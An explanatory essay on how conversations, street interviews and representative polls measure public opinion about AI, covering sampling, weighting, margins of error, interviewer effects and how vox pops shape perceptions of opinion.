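# Conversations and polls as evidence of public opinion on AI

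## What is being measured, and the two kinds of evidence

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is what the members of a large group, usually the adults of one country, believe and feel about AI and want done about it. People who study it use two kinds of evidence. Anecdotal evidence consists of impressions from conversations, such as street interviews, in which nobody followed a fixed procedure for choosing the people, questioning them or recording their replies. In a poll, researchers ask the same questions in the same way of people who represent the whole group, then report how many gave each answer. Planned interviews and focus groups fall between the two, since researchers choose the participants and topics beforehand but then let people talk.

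Two writers on LessWrong, an online forum where many members discuss the risks of AI, disagreed about whether conversations or polls are better evidence. The AI researcher Leo Gao published *My hobby* (2026) there in March. Gao had stopped strangers at a conference to settle an argument among friends, and later paid a polling service to survey the American public. Such services adjust their results statistically because their respondents are not representative of the country. Gao said he was generally sceptical of such adjustments, but called them "way better than anecdata", a joking word for anecdotes treated as data. That July, another member wrote up a month of street interviews about AI, and a commenter called these impressions some of the best "data" available on what the public thinks. The commenter added that yes/no questions in online or telephone questionnaires are "extremely limited".

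The commenter argued that anyone who analyses interviews must make many hard choices about what people meant, so a long account by the person who heard every reply may be worth more than a formal tally, and it takes far less work. Gao's experience suggested the opposite. Conversations had given Gao the sense that living forever was a deeply unpopular idea, but in the poll 66% of respondents said they would choose it, given perfect health and the freedom to change their minds, and 14% said they would not. The two writers were not responding to each other, and Gao wanted percentages while the commenter wanted to know how people think.

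### Four different quantities

The political scientist V.O. Key Jr. defined public opinion as the views of private citizens that a government would be wise to take into account. Scott Keeter quotes this definition approvingly in *Polling course overview*, an introduction to polling from the Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation. To apply it to AI, a government would have to find out how many people hold an opinion, why they hold it, how much it matters to them and what they would do about it. A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

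The first thing to measure is how many people hold a view. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimated that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only a count over a well-chosen sample can produce such a figure. An interviewer who has talked with sixty strangers may know that the worry was common among them, but can't work out from that what share of the country has it.

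Conversation is better than polling for learning people's reasons. Keeter grants that open-ended conversation makes it easier to explore what words mean to people, why they believe something and how strongly they feel. Polls can do some of this by including open-ended questions. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast. Pew asked Americans how risky AI was for society, and 57% rated the risks high or very high. Pew then asked them to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, at 27%, was the erosion of human abilities and connections, followed by inaccurate information at 18% and loss of control over AI at 17%. Only 9% of answers concerned the loss of jobs. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, who follows AI closely, told Yam that the top answer surprised him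 most. If someone like him had written a list of options for people to pick from, that answer might well have been missing.

How much an issue matters to people can change while their opinion on it stays the same, and pollsters who ask only about opinion will miss the change. Keeter gives the example of abortion in the United States. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022, Pew saw no dramatic shift in whether people thought it should be legal. But the share of registered voters who called it very important to their vote in that year's midterm elections rose from 43% in March to 56% in August.

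Of the four, what people would do is the hardest to learn from anything they say. In the research review *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that people who support a use of AI do not necessarily intend to use it, and that people who oppose it may never act on their objection, in daily life or in politics. They distinguish thinking, feeling and acting, and report how often researchers have asked about each. In 189 public opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023, 88% of the questions dealt with what people know or judge, 7% with behaviour and 4% with emotion. These figures give the commenter's complaint about polls some support, but pollsters chose those questions and could choose others.

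### Two ways to go wrong

Whatever is being measured, an investigator can go wrong by hearing from the wrong people or by misunderstanding the people they hear from. Dreksler and colleagues likewise trace the difficulties of survey research to two central issues, the sample and the content of the questions. Methodologists at the Pew Research Center list five types of error. Three concern who is heard: coverage error, when the list from which pollsters draw leaves out part of the public; sampling error, which arises by chance in drawing the sample; and nonresponse error, when people who answer differ from those who do not. The fourth, measurement error, is the gap between an answer and what the person really thinks or does. The fifth covers mistakes made afterwards in processing and adjusting the data.

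A survey can ask the wrong people without asking a confusing question, and the reverse is also possible. Gao walked around NeurIPS, the largest gathering of AI researchers, and asked 38 people what "AGI" stands for. Only 63% knew that it stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can. The question has a right answer, so there was little room for misreading it. The people Gao asked were suitable for a claim about NeurIPS attendees, but not for one about Americans. A pollster would have the opposite problem if they asked a perfectly random sample of the country about "algorithmic bias". Yam says Pew would not use that term with the general public because many people would not follow it. Yam thinks even "AI recognises patterns in data" is too difficult, because a retired aunt who has not used a computer at work for a decade might wonder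 what the data are and what a pattern is.

Conversations can be misread too. A listener can ask what someone meant, which a questionnaire doesn't allow, but the listener's presence can influence the answers. Gao always had a companion when collecting answers, and noticed that people responded with more or less enthusiasm depending on who the companion was.

Talking to more people does not fix either failure. People who distrust anecdotes often make this point by saying that the plural of "anecdote" is not "data", but the earliest known form of the saying is the opposite. Shapiro (2004), in *"Plural of anecdote is data" (Ray Wolfinger)*, quoted an e-mail from the political scientist Raymond Wolfinger, who remembered saying "The plural of anecdote is data" in a Stanford seminar in 1969–70, after a student dismissed a simple factual statement as a mere anecdote. That date rests on Wolfinger's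 memory more than thirty years later. The positive form was in print by 1980, when Roger Noll used it in a chapter on health care regulation and credited Wolfinger, according to the quotation collection WIST (2020). O'Toole (2010), in *Quote*, also found it in a volume from a 1981 conference on the US Congress. In 2004 Shapiro remarked that the saying had turned into its opposite in some people's minds.

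O'Toole thinks there is a case for both versions. Each data point is an anecdote, so a collection of them is data, but a haphazard collection carries the biases of the process that produced it. Perfors had already made the first point in *The singular of data is anecdote*, in almost the same words as the LessWrong commenter in 2026. A blog post called *The plural of anecdote* argues for Wolfinger's version on the practical ground that someone who thinks of data as a collection of single observations is more likely to ask which observations are missing and how well the others were measured. These questions correspond to the two failures already described, and they apply to a poll of 3,000 as much as to a month of street interviews.

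### The vocabulary of polls

The population is the whole group that a claim is about, and the sample is the part of it that answers. When Pew surveyed Americans about AI in June 2026, the population was all US adults, more than 260 million people, and the sample was 3,488 of them.

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys on AI and accepted only surveys that used such samples. Quinnipiac's pollsters called randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. The other four organisations surveyed members of standing panels, whom they or others had recruited at random, mostly by post. Roser excluded opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, usually for rewards, because anyone can join and the results can be badly biased.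 Gao's figures for Americans come from roughly this kind of respondent, whom Gao describes as people who answer polls on the internet in exchange for gift cards.

Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population figures. In the simplest form, each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose that people without a college degree make up 60% of a country but only 40% of a sample. Each of them counts as 60/40 = 1.5 people, and each graduate as 40/60, or about 0.67. If 60% of the non-graduates and 40% of the graduates worry about AI, the raw result is 48% worried and the weighted result is 52%. These numbers are invented, but Keeter confirms that graduates are more likely to answer polls. The method assumes that the non-graduates who took part think like those who did not. Random selection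 gives some reason to believe this. Keeter notes that opt-in panels depend much more on weighting to make the sample representative.

The margin of error is the range within which a result would usually fall by chance in sampling alone. For a simple random sample of n people in which a share p give some answer, the conventional 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If Gao's 38 researchers had been a random sample of the conference, the margin on 63% would have been about 15 percentage points, wide enough to include Gao's original guess that half the people there would not know the term. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters over web panels, gives a margin of 4.0 points, while the formula gives at most 3.1. The pollsters do not explain the difference, but weighting usually makes a sample less precise, and a simple random sample of about 600 people would have a margin of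 4.0. As Keeter cautions, no such figure captures every source of error. It does not account for loaded questions or for the absence of people who never joined a web panel.

People answer a closed question by picking from a fixed list. Since 2021, for example, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. An open-ended question lets people answer in their own words. According to the trip's web page, *bike trip*, the street interviewer whose account drew the LessWrong comment had planned to ask everybody to complete the sentence "In 10 years, AI will ______." Someone has to interpret and sort the replies to a question like that before they can be counted.

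The topline is the overall percentage for each answer to a closed question, and reading only part of it can mislead. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 43% of adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought the risks were greater, and 14% thought the benefits were greater. A reader who saw only the last two figures would know that pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but not that the largest group thought the risks and benefits were equal.

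A survey's mode is how people take it, whether by web, telephone, mail or face to face. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults about AI by telephone in March 2026, while Gallup surveyed 3,270 on the web that May. A live interviewer can persuade people to take part and keep them on the subject. But people tend to give a stranger answers that make a good impression, so Keeter thinks they may be more honest when they read the questions alone.

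### Why AI is a hard subject

"AI" covers many technologies. Researchers have asked about self-driving cars, chatbots, facial recognition, and AI in medicine or government, but most often they have asked about AI in general, which leaves each person to decide what the term means. A notable share of respondents to Pew's open-ended question mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some were judging AI with a film villain in mind, while others were presumably thinking of an app on their phone. Dreksler and colleagues add that even experts disagree about what counts as AI.

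The technology also changes faster than surveys do. In 2021 Pew introduced its question with a definition that used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognizing speech and pictures as examples; by 2026 the wording was simply "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) presents the answers as a single trend. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in 2026. AI systems advanced enormously between 2023 and 2026, so people who gave the same answer in both years may have been judging quite different machines. Opinion has moved on other questions. When Gao described superhuman AI to Americans in mid-2025, 25% thought it would ever be possible; about half a year later, 35% did.

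Finally, many people have little experience with AI to draw on. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a Pew finding that 49% of Americans use chatbots at least occasionally, up from 33% in 2024, so about half do not. Yam points out that others use AI without knowing it, because companies build it into products people already have. Pew found that 95% had heard or read at least a little about AI, but a third said they were not sure whether it would benefit or harm them personally. Yam likens this third to undecided voters. A street interviewer can explain AI to someone who is unsure and then ask again, but the new answer may depend a good deal on the explanation.

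## Informal conversations and street interviews

For *What do you think of artificial intelligence?*, Weinstein (2026) photographed six San Francisco residents and published their answers on the local news site Mission Local, which asks people in the city one "big question" every week. Ariel S. expected humanity to survive and called AI a revolutionary technology when people use it appropriately, but did not want to read AI-written books or see AI art everywhere. Jake H. said people had better be nice in their prompts, because AIs would be deciding their fate within a couple of years. Ariel's answer contains at least four opinions, but a poll that offered only "more excited" or "more concerned" would have recorded one. However, six people in a city at the centre of the AI industry can't show how common either attitude is, even in San Francisco.

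Three larger efforts show what informal interviewers can learn by talking to more people, and what problems remain. One interviewer cycled across the country having open-ended conversations, another went door to door with a questionnaire, and Gao asked a single question with a right answer.

### Three interviewers

The street interviewer whose account drew the LessWrong comment about yes/no questions travelled by bicycle and train from Chicago to a gathering called "plzdontkillus" in Berkeley, California. The interviewer spent about three weeks on the road, riding some 50 miles a day, and talked with a wide variety of people about the future of AI and philosophy. At the gathering, the interviewer spent another ten days or so talking with more people, many of them young company founders. The interviewer recorded interviews, posted short clips on social media and had most of the transcripts,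 but reported conclusions using terms such as "almost no one" and "most people", without counts. The main conclusion was that nearly everybody is worried about AI or becomes worried after thinking about it a little.

The cyclist interviewed the city clerk of Danville, Iowa, a town of about 900 people, presuming that the clerk was about the most tech-savvy person there. The cyclist offered the interview as a sense of the upper end of what people in Iowa understand about AI. Other people in Danville, or at Iowa's universities and software companies, may know more about technology than the clerk, so the interview is good evidence only of the clerk's own views.

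Another LessWrong member, helped by two friends, used a questionnaire to ask 101 people in New York and New Jersey about the impact of AI. They rang doorbells for about half of the interviews and approached people outdoors, mostly in parks, for the rest. Around ten respondents spoke only Spanish. The LessWrong member had built a phone app to record the replies and a planning tool to choose neighbourhoods that would make the sample more representative of the country. The survey falls somewhere between anecdotal evidence and a poll, because the questions were more or less fixed but the method of choosing people was not.

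According to *My hobby*, Gao's question at NeurIPS began as a bet. Gao's friends were arguing about how out of touch the San Francisco Bay Area is with everyone else, and Gao claimed that half the people at the conference would not know the term AGI. Gao asked people there to help settle the bet, then asked whether they knew what the letters stood for. Anyone who said yes had to give the full term. Most people agreed to answer, and 24 of 38 (63%) got it right. Most of the others said no, though a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence" and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence".

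Gao left out two people who said yes but walked away before explaining what the letters stand for. Including them would have made the share 26 of 40 (65%) if both knew the answer, or 60% if neither did. Several other people refused to take part. Readers suggested that some researchers might have said no because they consider AGI a buzzword without a clear meaning, or because they wanted to hear what the stranger would tell them. Gao had guarded against the first possibility by asking only what the letters stand for, not what AGI means, and by adding "the acronym AGI" when someone looked puzzled. Those who said no had seemed confused rather than dismissive.

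### What the New York canvasser found

The canvasser met very few people who were excited about AI. Almost everyone worried that superhuman AI could become too powerful for humans to control, and the vast majority supported slower development and international treaties to limit AI. Of the 96 people who gave an opinion on whether anyone should develop superhuman AI, only two wanted development to go ahead under current regulations or as fast as possible. Even people who had called themselves more excited than concerned often voiced worries once superhuman AI came up. The canvasser thought many of them were excited because they did not believe such AI was possible.

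These results are lopsided, and the canvasser acknowledged many possible sources of bias, starting with the choice of places. New Yorkers are richer than the average American and live far closer together, so the canvasser looked for poorer and less crowded neighbourhoods. A reader objected that the less crowded parts of New York are generally wealthier. The canvasser replied that the planning tool accounted for both income and density, and had led to an area reputed to be the city's murder capital, where the most productive session took place. The canvasser agreed that the better-off residents of each neighbourhood were still more likely to be sampled, and tried to correct for this by assuming that respondents earned more than the local median. The sample was fairly close to the country in ethnicity, income, education and politics, but that match is partly based on estimates, and everyone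 in the sample was in New York or New Jersey.

At the doors, a lit window was a sign that somebody was home, but the canvasser pointed out that people who leave their lights on or their windows uncovered may differ from people who don't. Lights are also most useful as a sign after dark, which presumably favours people who spend their evenings at home. In the parks, the interviewers chose whom to approach. The canvasser advised anyone who wanted to try it to walk up to whoever looks open to a chat, but such people may well have different opinions from those who don't, and matching the sample on income and education doesn't correct for that.

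The question about developing superhuman AI had too many options for a listener to remember, and they did not fall on a simple scale. The canvasser therefore split it, first asking whether anyone should develop such AI at all, then reading the finer options only to those who said yes. Someone who would have picked "only once it is proven safe" from the full list might answer "no" to the first question. The canvasser noticed that the results differed from a Future of Life Institute poll and wondered whether the split was responsible, but thought it unlikely because even the people who said yes mostly wanted serious regulation. The poll was probably the one in the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which covered 2,000 US adults. Three quarters of them wanted strong regulation of AI development.

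Some people talked at length without ever answering a question, or got angry when the canvasser asked them to choose one of the options. In these cases the canvasser picked the answer that seemed to fit best. If ten of the 101 people were like this (an invented number), an interviewer who expected worry and recorded all ten as worried could raise the worried share by up to ten percentage points without misreporting anything a respondent had clearly said. The usual safeguard is to have a second person classify the same replies without seeing the first person's choices, which requires a recording or full notes.

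A few of the people they met had never heard of AI. The canvasser described it to them as a computer that does the thinking of humans, and gave ChatGPT, self-driving cars, Siri and Alexa as examples. Self-driving cars often helped most. The explanation was sensible, since without it these people would have had no opinion to give, but it probably left some of them thinking of cars when they gave their opinion of AI.

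### A clause that turned answers around

The canvasser also asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for a politician who supported "limits on developing more powerful AI". Some respondents said they hated AI, never used it and were very worried about it, but then answered "much less likely". The canvasser concluded that they had remembered the last few words, "more powerful AI", but forgotten "limits". An earlier version said "controls" instead of "limits", and at least one person took it to mean that politicians would get control of the AIs. Other respondents understood the question but still answered "less likely" because they did not trust any politician.

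Four different people could therefore give the same answer: one who misheard the question, one who fears politicians running the machines, one who dislikes politicians in general, and one who opposes limits on AI. All four look alike in a table of results. The canvasser could tell some of them apart because people talk while they answer. If someone says that AI is terrible and then rejects a candidate who would restrain it, they have probably misunderstood the question, and the canvasser can repeat it. On a web form, the same person clicks "much less likely" and goes on to the next page. An analyst might later notice that some worried respondents had rejected the candidate, but could not tell from the clicks which had misread the question and which distrusted politicians.

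Readers of *My hobby* made a similar point about the questions Gao put to Americans online. One said they knew many people who cannot say yes to a hypothetical question if they think the situation is impossible, so their "no" to living forever means only that nothing lasts forever. Another replied that such a person might want to ask what the question assumes, but the website has no way for them to do so. The New York canvasser, who spoke to people in person, met a couple who declined to say whether anyone should develop superhuman AI because they did not believe it could exist. The canvasser knew why they had declined and left them out of the count. On an online form, they might have clicked "no" and been counted as opponents of superhuman AI.

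People can reread a question on a web form, but a listener hears a long sentence only once, so part of the trouble with "limits" probably came from reading it aloud. While trying to fix the question, the canvasser changed "controls" to "limits" and eventually began saying the phrase about limits twice. People interviewed early and late therefore heard slightly different questions, and their answers strictly should not be combined in one total. An interviewer who keeps improving the question learns more about how people understand it but less about how many would give each answer. The canvasser concluded that a question should be the simplest sentence possible, with no word that changes the meaning of a later one, and should ask about a law instead of a politician.

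### How interviewers change the answers

An interviewer effect is a change in answers caused by who asks, how they ask, or how they record the reply. Gao had the impression that people's enthusiasm depended on which companion was standing nearby, which would be an effect of who asks. The canvassers in New York may have had a similar influence without noticing it. One of the friends, who had once canvassed for a political candidate, found this survey much less standardised than that work. About nine in ten of the people they spoke to that day seemed to speak no English, and the same friend was glad of the chance to practise Spanish. Respondents may well give shorter and simpler answers to an interviewer who is still learning their language.

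The cyclist's account is most useful for showing how an interviewer's approach can affect the answers, because it describes the method openly. The cyclist sometimes argued with people, sometimes only listened and sometimes explained things they had misunderstood, and was not entirely sure what the interviews were supposed to convince anyone of. In many conversations, people first tended to agree that AI was already about as capable as a human, or close to it. They were then willing to accept that AI could improve itself and that intelligence could go far beyond the human level, and next that superintelligent AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. The cyclist waited until then to ask what they thought would happen, and they typically replied that it would be pretty scary.

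Each of those steps is disputed, and a passer-by who has never considered it can easily go along with it out of agreement or politeness. The last answer therefore shows that people who have just granted the premises find the conclusion frightening. It does not show how many of them believed the premises before the conversation or would still believe them a week later. The cyclist partly acknowledged this, writing that the case for regulation is very strong with the average person if they expect powerful AI fairly soon and someone prompts them to think ten years ahead.

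Something similar happened when people complained about the water that AI data centres use. The cyclist told them it was not a huge concern, and most accepted this and moved on to a different worry. The cyclist concluded that water had been a stand-in for a deeper fear of change. That may be right, but people who did not want to argue about water with a well-informed stranger filming them would probably have changed the subject too. A second interviewer would have to hear the same complaint and say nothing to separate the two explanations. Arguing did not always change people's minds. When the New York canvasser told one man that a ban would slow AI down a great deal, since building it takes a lot of money and many developers, the man said that was irrelevant.

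*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how about an hour of argument changed people's estimates of the risk from AI. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book's argument. He then spent about 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and another 13 answering the audience. Before and after the event, people anonymously estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies go ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change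 it.

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. The groups had started from similar estimates, so their later differences arose during the event. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, though they had known the arguments for only an hour.

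The audience had chosen to hear about a book with an alarming title, no comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk, and one of the two people reporting the results was the speaker. Kestin and Soares also point out that people who have just listened to a case for danger may feel some pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously. That weakness hardly matters for judging street interviews, because persuasion and politeness both change the recorded answer. Politeness plays a larger part on the street, where respondents answer the person who made the argument face to face. According to the cyclist, almost no one met on the road had much idea of what AI can now do, which makes them similar to the newcomers at Harvard, who changed their answers the most.

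An interviewer who wants to know what people already think can ask for their opinion and write it down before explaining or arguing. Asking again afterward gives evidence about which arguments people find convincing, as long as the interviewer keeps the two answers separate.

### What small numbers can show

Informal conversations and street interviews reach only a small number of people, even if the interviewer doesn't influence their answers. They can show that some people hold a view, but not reliably how common it is.

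Suppose that 10% of the population holds some view, and that every conversation is with a person drawn at random from that population. The chance that any one person does not hold the view is 0.9. The chance that 20 people in a row do not hold it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.9²⁰, which is about 0.12. So the view turns up at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, about 88%, provided that people mention it when they hold it. The same calculation for other shares and numbers of conversations gives these chances of meeting a view at least once:

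| Share of people who hold the view | 10 conversations | 20 conversations | 30 conversations | 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 96% | over 99% |

A few weeks of conversation should bring up most views that are fairly common. In New York the canvassers met people who had never heard of AI, which astonished one of the friends. This was not very surprising, because Pew's figures imply that roughly one American in twenty has never heard of it. If that is right, a random sample of 101 would include at least one such person more than 99% of the time. A single respondent can also be enough to reveal an ambiguous question. After one person took "controls on AI" to mean politicians taking control of the AIs, the canvasser knew the question could be read that way and had good reason to rewrite it.

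Not hearing a view in conversation is weaker evidence that few people hold it than it seems. If 10% of people hold a view, there is still about a 4% chance that 30 random conversations will all miss it, since 0.9³⁰ is 0.04. Statisticians usually reject a figure only when the result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so hearing a view from none of 30 people rules out only shares above roughly 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of people asked gives this limit approximately. Gao reports in *My hobby* that asking strangers on the street, away from the conference, suggested that the share of Americans who know what AGI stands for would round down to 0%. Even if 30 strangers in a row didn't know, a tenth of the country's adults, or over 26 million people, still could.

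Estimating how many people know a term is harder still. Even if Gao's 38 people had been a random sample of everyone at NeurIPS, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, would put the share who knew the term between about 47% and 77%. If exactly half of the attendees knew it, as Gao had bet, about 7% of random samples of 38 would still include 24 or more people who did. Gao asked 115 people at the next year's conference, and a random sample of that size has a smaller margin of about nine points either way.

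Averages from small samples are just as unreliable. At another AI conference in 2025, Gao asked 21 people for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe for humanity. The mean was 18.7% and the median 10%. If one person had answered 90% instead of 10%, the mean would have risen by almost four points. Small samples can show that a view exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

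The calculations also overstate how much real street interviews reveal, because they assume that each person is chosen at random from the whole population. People in one park on one afternoon tend to live in the same neighbourhood, and often share a language and an income bracket. Interviewing twenty of them may reveal little more than interviewing five, and a view held mainly in small towns might never come up, however many people the interviewer stops. The cyclist's route through several states was better in this respect than a month in one city would have been.

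A small sample can still refute a guess that is far off. One reader of Gao's result would have been surprised by anything below 95%. The upper end of the interval is 77%, so chance in who was sampled is not a plausible explanation for the gap. Refusals do not explain it either, because about 240 people who knew the term would have had to turn Gao away, and most of those approached agreed to answer. The remaining possibility is that 12 of the 14 people who failed to give the right answer knew it and pretended not to.

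## How accurate people's impressions of public opinion are

The reader who expected at least 95% of researchers at NeurIPS to know the term AGI had not asked any of them. Presumably the reader and their colleagues all knew it. Most people judge public opinion in much the same way, from their own views, their acquaintances, the news and what they see online. Any of these can badly mislead an individual, although pollsters have found a good use for what people know about their acquaintances.

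### The false consensus effect

In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get course credit, but 48 agreed. Each student then estimated what percentage of others would agree. The average estimate was 62% among students who had agreed and 33% among those who had refused.

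The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who make a choice to think it more common than people who make the opposite choice think it is. People can show this effect without overestimating how common their choice is. As Ross and colleagues point out, someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but probably finds it less odd than other people do. In the sandwich-board experiment, 60% of the students agreed. Those who agreed estimated that share almost correctly, while those who refused guessed 27 points too low. Relying on one's own view to estimate public opinion causes the largest errors when that view is unusual, and someone in the majority may do it and still be about right.

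The effect also appeared in questionnaires. Another 80 students described themselves on 34 points and estimated how many college students were like them. On 32 of the 34, students who put themselves in a category thought it more common than the other students did. Some of the largest differences concerned predictions about society. Students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within ten years estimated that 63% of students expected this, while the others estimated 35%. The differences were small for everyday activities such as watching television or playing tennis. Many opinions about AI are also predictions about society, so the effect may be strong for them too. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári's *False Consensus Effect* describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall.

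Using one's own view to estimate other people's can be reasonable. Suppose a student has no idea how many people would wear the sign and considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The student's own choice is then a sample of one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula in probability theory, gives the best estimate as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of people observed and s is the number who agreed. A student who agreed should estimate 2/3, or 67%, and a student who refused 1/3, or 33%. The Stanford students came close to both figures. The mistake is to give one's own view the same weight after learning about other people. Once someone has heard from 100 randomly chosen people, their own answer should change the estimate by only about one percentage point.

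### A few voices in the news

Journalists often illustrate a story with short interviews, known as vox pops, with ordinary people such as the six San Franciscans Weinstein photographed. The communication researcher Dolf Zillmann and colleagues tested how such examples affect readers in a 1992 experiment. Their article stated that a third of the people on a certain diet regained the weight they had lost. All the dieters described in one version had regained it, compared with half or a third in other versions. Readers forgot the statistic and relied more on the individual dieters, according to *What Vox Pops Say and How That Matters*, a report on a later experiment with television news.

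Zillmann's group ran a similar study in 1996 with an article stating that 30% of family farms lose money each year. *Qualitative Quotes* (Gaskins, Barabas and Jerit, 2020) reports that readers overestimated the share when most of the quoted farmers were failing, and that their estimates were more accurate when a third were. Examples can therefore help people take in a number if the journalist chooses them in the right proportions.

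Daschmann's *Vox Pop & Polls* (2000) examined how people judge the climate of opinion when the media report both poll results and statements by voters. According to *What Vox Pops Say and How That Matters*, the people quoted in this experiment and an earlier one influenced the audience regardless of how strong their arguments were or what statistics or other information about public opinion accompanied them. One explanation is that people take a few apparently random strangers to be typical of everyone. Another is that people remember a vivid speaker more easily than a percentage.

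The television experiment used a news item about a minute long, made with a real Flemish news anchor, on whether the government should spend money on roads or on cycle highways. The four people interviewed in the street either all favoured roads or all favoured cycling. Each of 2,175 internet panel members watched one version, then rated what most Flemings wanted on a scale from 1 (strongly for cycling) to 7 (strongly for roads). The average was 4.98 among viewers who saw four supporters of roads and 4.04 among those who saw four supporters of cycling. The two groups' own preferences also differed, by about half a point. Interviewees who stated an opinion outright influenced viewers' impressions of public opinion more than those who only told a story, such as one about falling off a bicycle because of a hole in the path.

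Some viewers heard the reporter call the interviews a "non-representative survey" of a few random Flemings. Broadcasters' guidelines recommend such warnings, but this one made no measurable difference, even though three quarters of the viewers who heard it in a pre-test understood it. The wording may partly explain this, because "random" can suggest a fair sample. The experiment also had no group that saw the item without interviews, so it cannot show how much either set of interviews changed what people thought. The item also didn't include a poll figure that viewers could compare with the interviews.

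Gaskins and colleagues did test quotations alongside a poll, and found much weaker effects. They asked students at an American university whether they would support a higher federal petrol tax. Support was 28% among students who read an unrelated story, 35% among those who read about a poll showing support for action on emissions, and 38% among those who read about the poll together with two quotations. The three-point difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment measured only the students' own opinions, whereas Daschmann asked about people's impressions of public opinion. There is therefore stronger evidence that a few individuals' views change people's estimates of public opinion than that they change people's own opinions.

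The people quoted in news stories may not be representative of the public, even when all of them took part in a proper poll. Gaskins and colleagues found 370 *New York Times* articles from 1980 to 2016 that combined the newspaper's own polls with follow-up quotations from a total of 1,392 people. During the polls, interviewers noted which respondents were talkative and willing to speak to a reporter, a rating labelled "chatty" in the codebooks. Highly educated respondents were 15 percentage points more likely to be rated chatty than the least educated. Black respondents were also more likely to get the rating when the interviewer was Black. The people journalists then chose to quote from this pool matched the whole sample on income and sex, but were older, better educated and less often Black or Hispanic.

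The quotations also leaned towards the main finding, with 83% supporting the headline and 16% contradicting it. If a headline reported that 55% of Americans feared AI, and 83% of the people quoted below it agreed, a reader who remembered the quotations better than the 55% figure would overestimate the size of the majority.

Polls can still influence people's expectations outside the laboratory. *Who's Hot and Who's Not* used a representative survey taken before the 2013 German federal election. People's sense of how popular each party was correlated closely with the opinions of those around them and the slant they saw in the media, but not with the poll results they remembered or their own opinion of the party. Yet poll results were the best predictor of how well people expected the parties to do in the election. People apparently know that polls are good for predicting election results,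 but judge the public mood by what they hear from the media and those around them.

### Asking people about their friends

Most election polls ask people how they will vote. Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, also asked people how their social contacts would vote. In the 2016 US presidential election, the answers about contacts predicted the candidates' vote shares more accurately than the answers about people's own intentions. These social-circle questions also improved predictions of the 2017 French presidential election. Keeping track of friends' votes is harder when there are many parties, but Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, found that social-circle questions still did better than questions about people's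 own intentions in two such elections.

This is surprising, because each answer is hearsay and most people have unrepresentative friends. Ellerbrock and Neumann observe in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that no individual can add up the opinions of millions of citizens. A pollster can approximate that total by combining many individuals' reports.

Suppose that half of a country supports a ban on some use of AI and half opposes it, and that 70% of each person's friends share that person's view. If people judge the country by their friends, supporters will estimate that 70% of the country supports the ban, and opponents will estimate 30%. Everybody will be wrong by 20 percentage points, and the gap between the two groups will look just like the false consensus effect, even if nobody projects their own opinion onto others. But the average estimate in a random sample will be about 50%, which is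 correct, because the sample will contain about as many supporters as opponents.

The errors cancel exactly if friendships are mutual, everyone has the same number of friends, and everyone reports correctly. If everyone has ten friends, each person appears in ten reports and makes up a tenth of each, so each person counts once in the population average. In reality, some people have many more friends than others and therefore count for more, so the cancellation is only approximate. The sample must also be representative, because asking only supporters would give 70%, however many of them the pollster asked.

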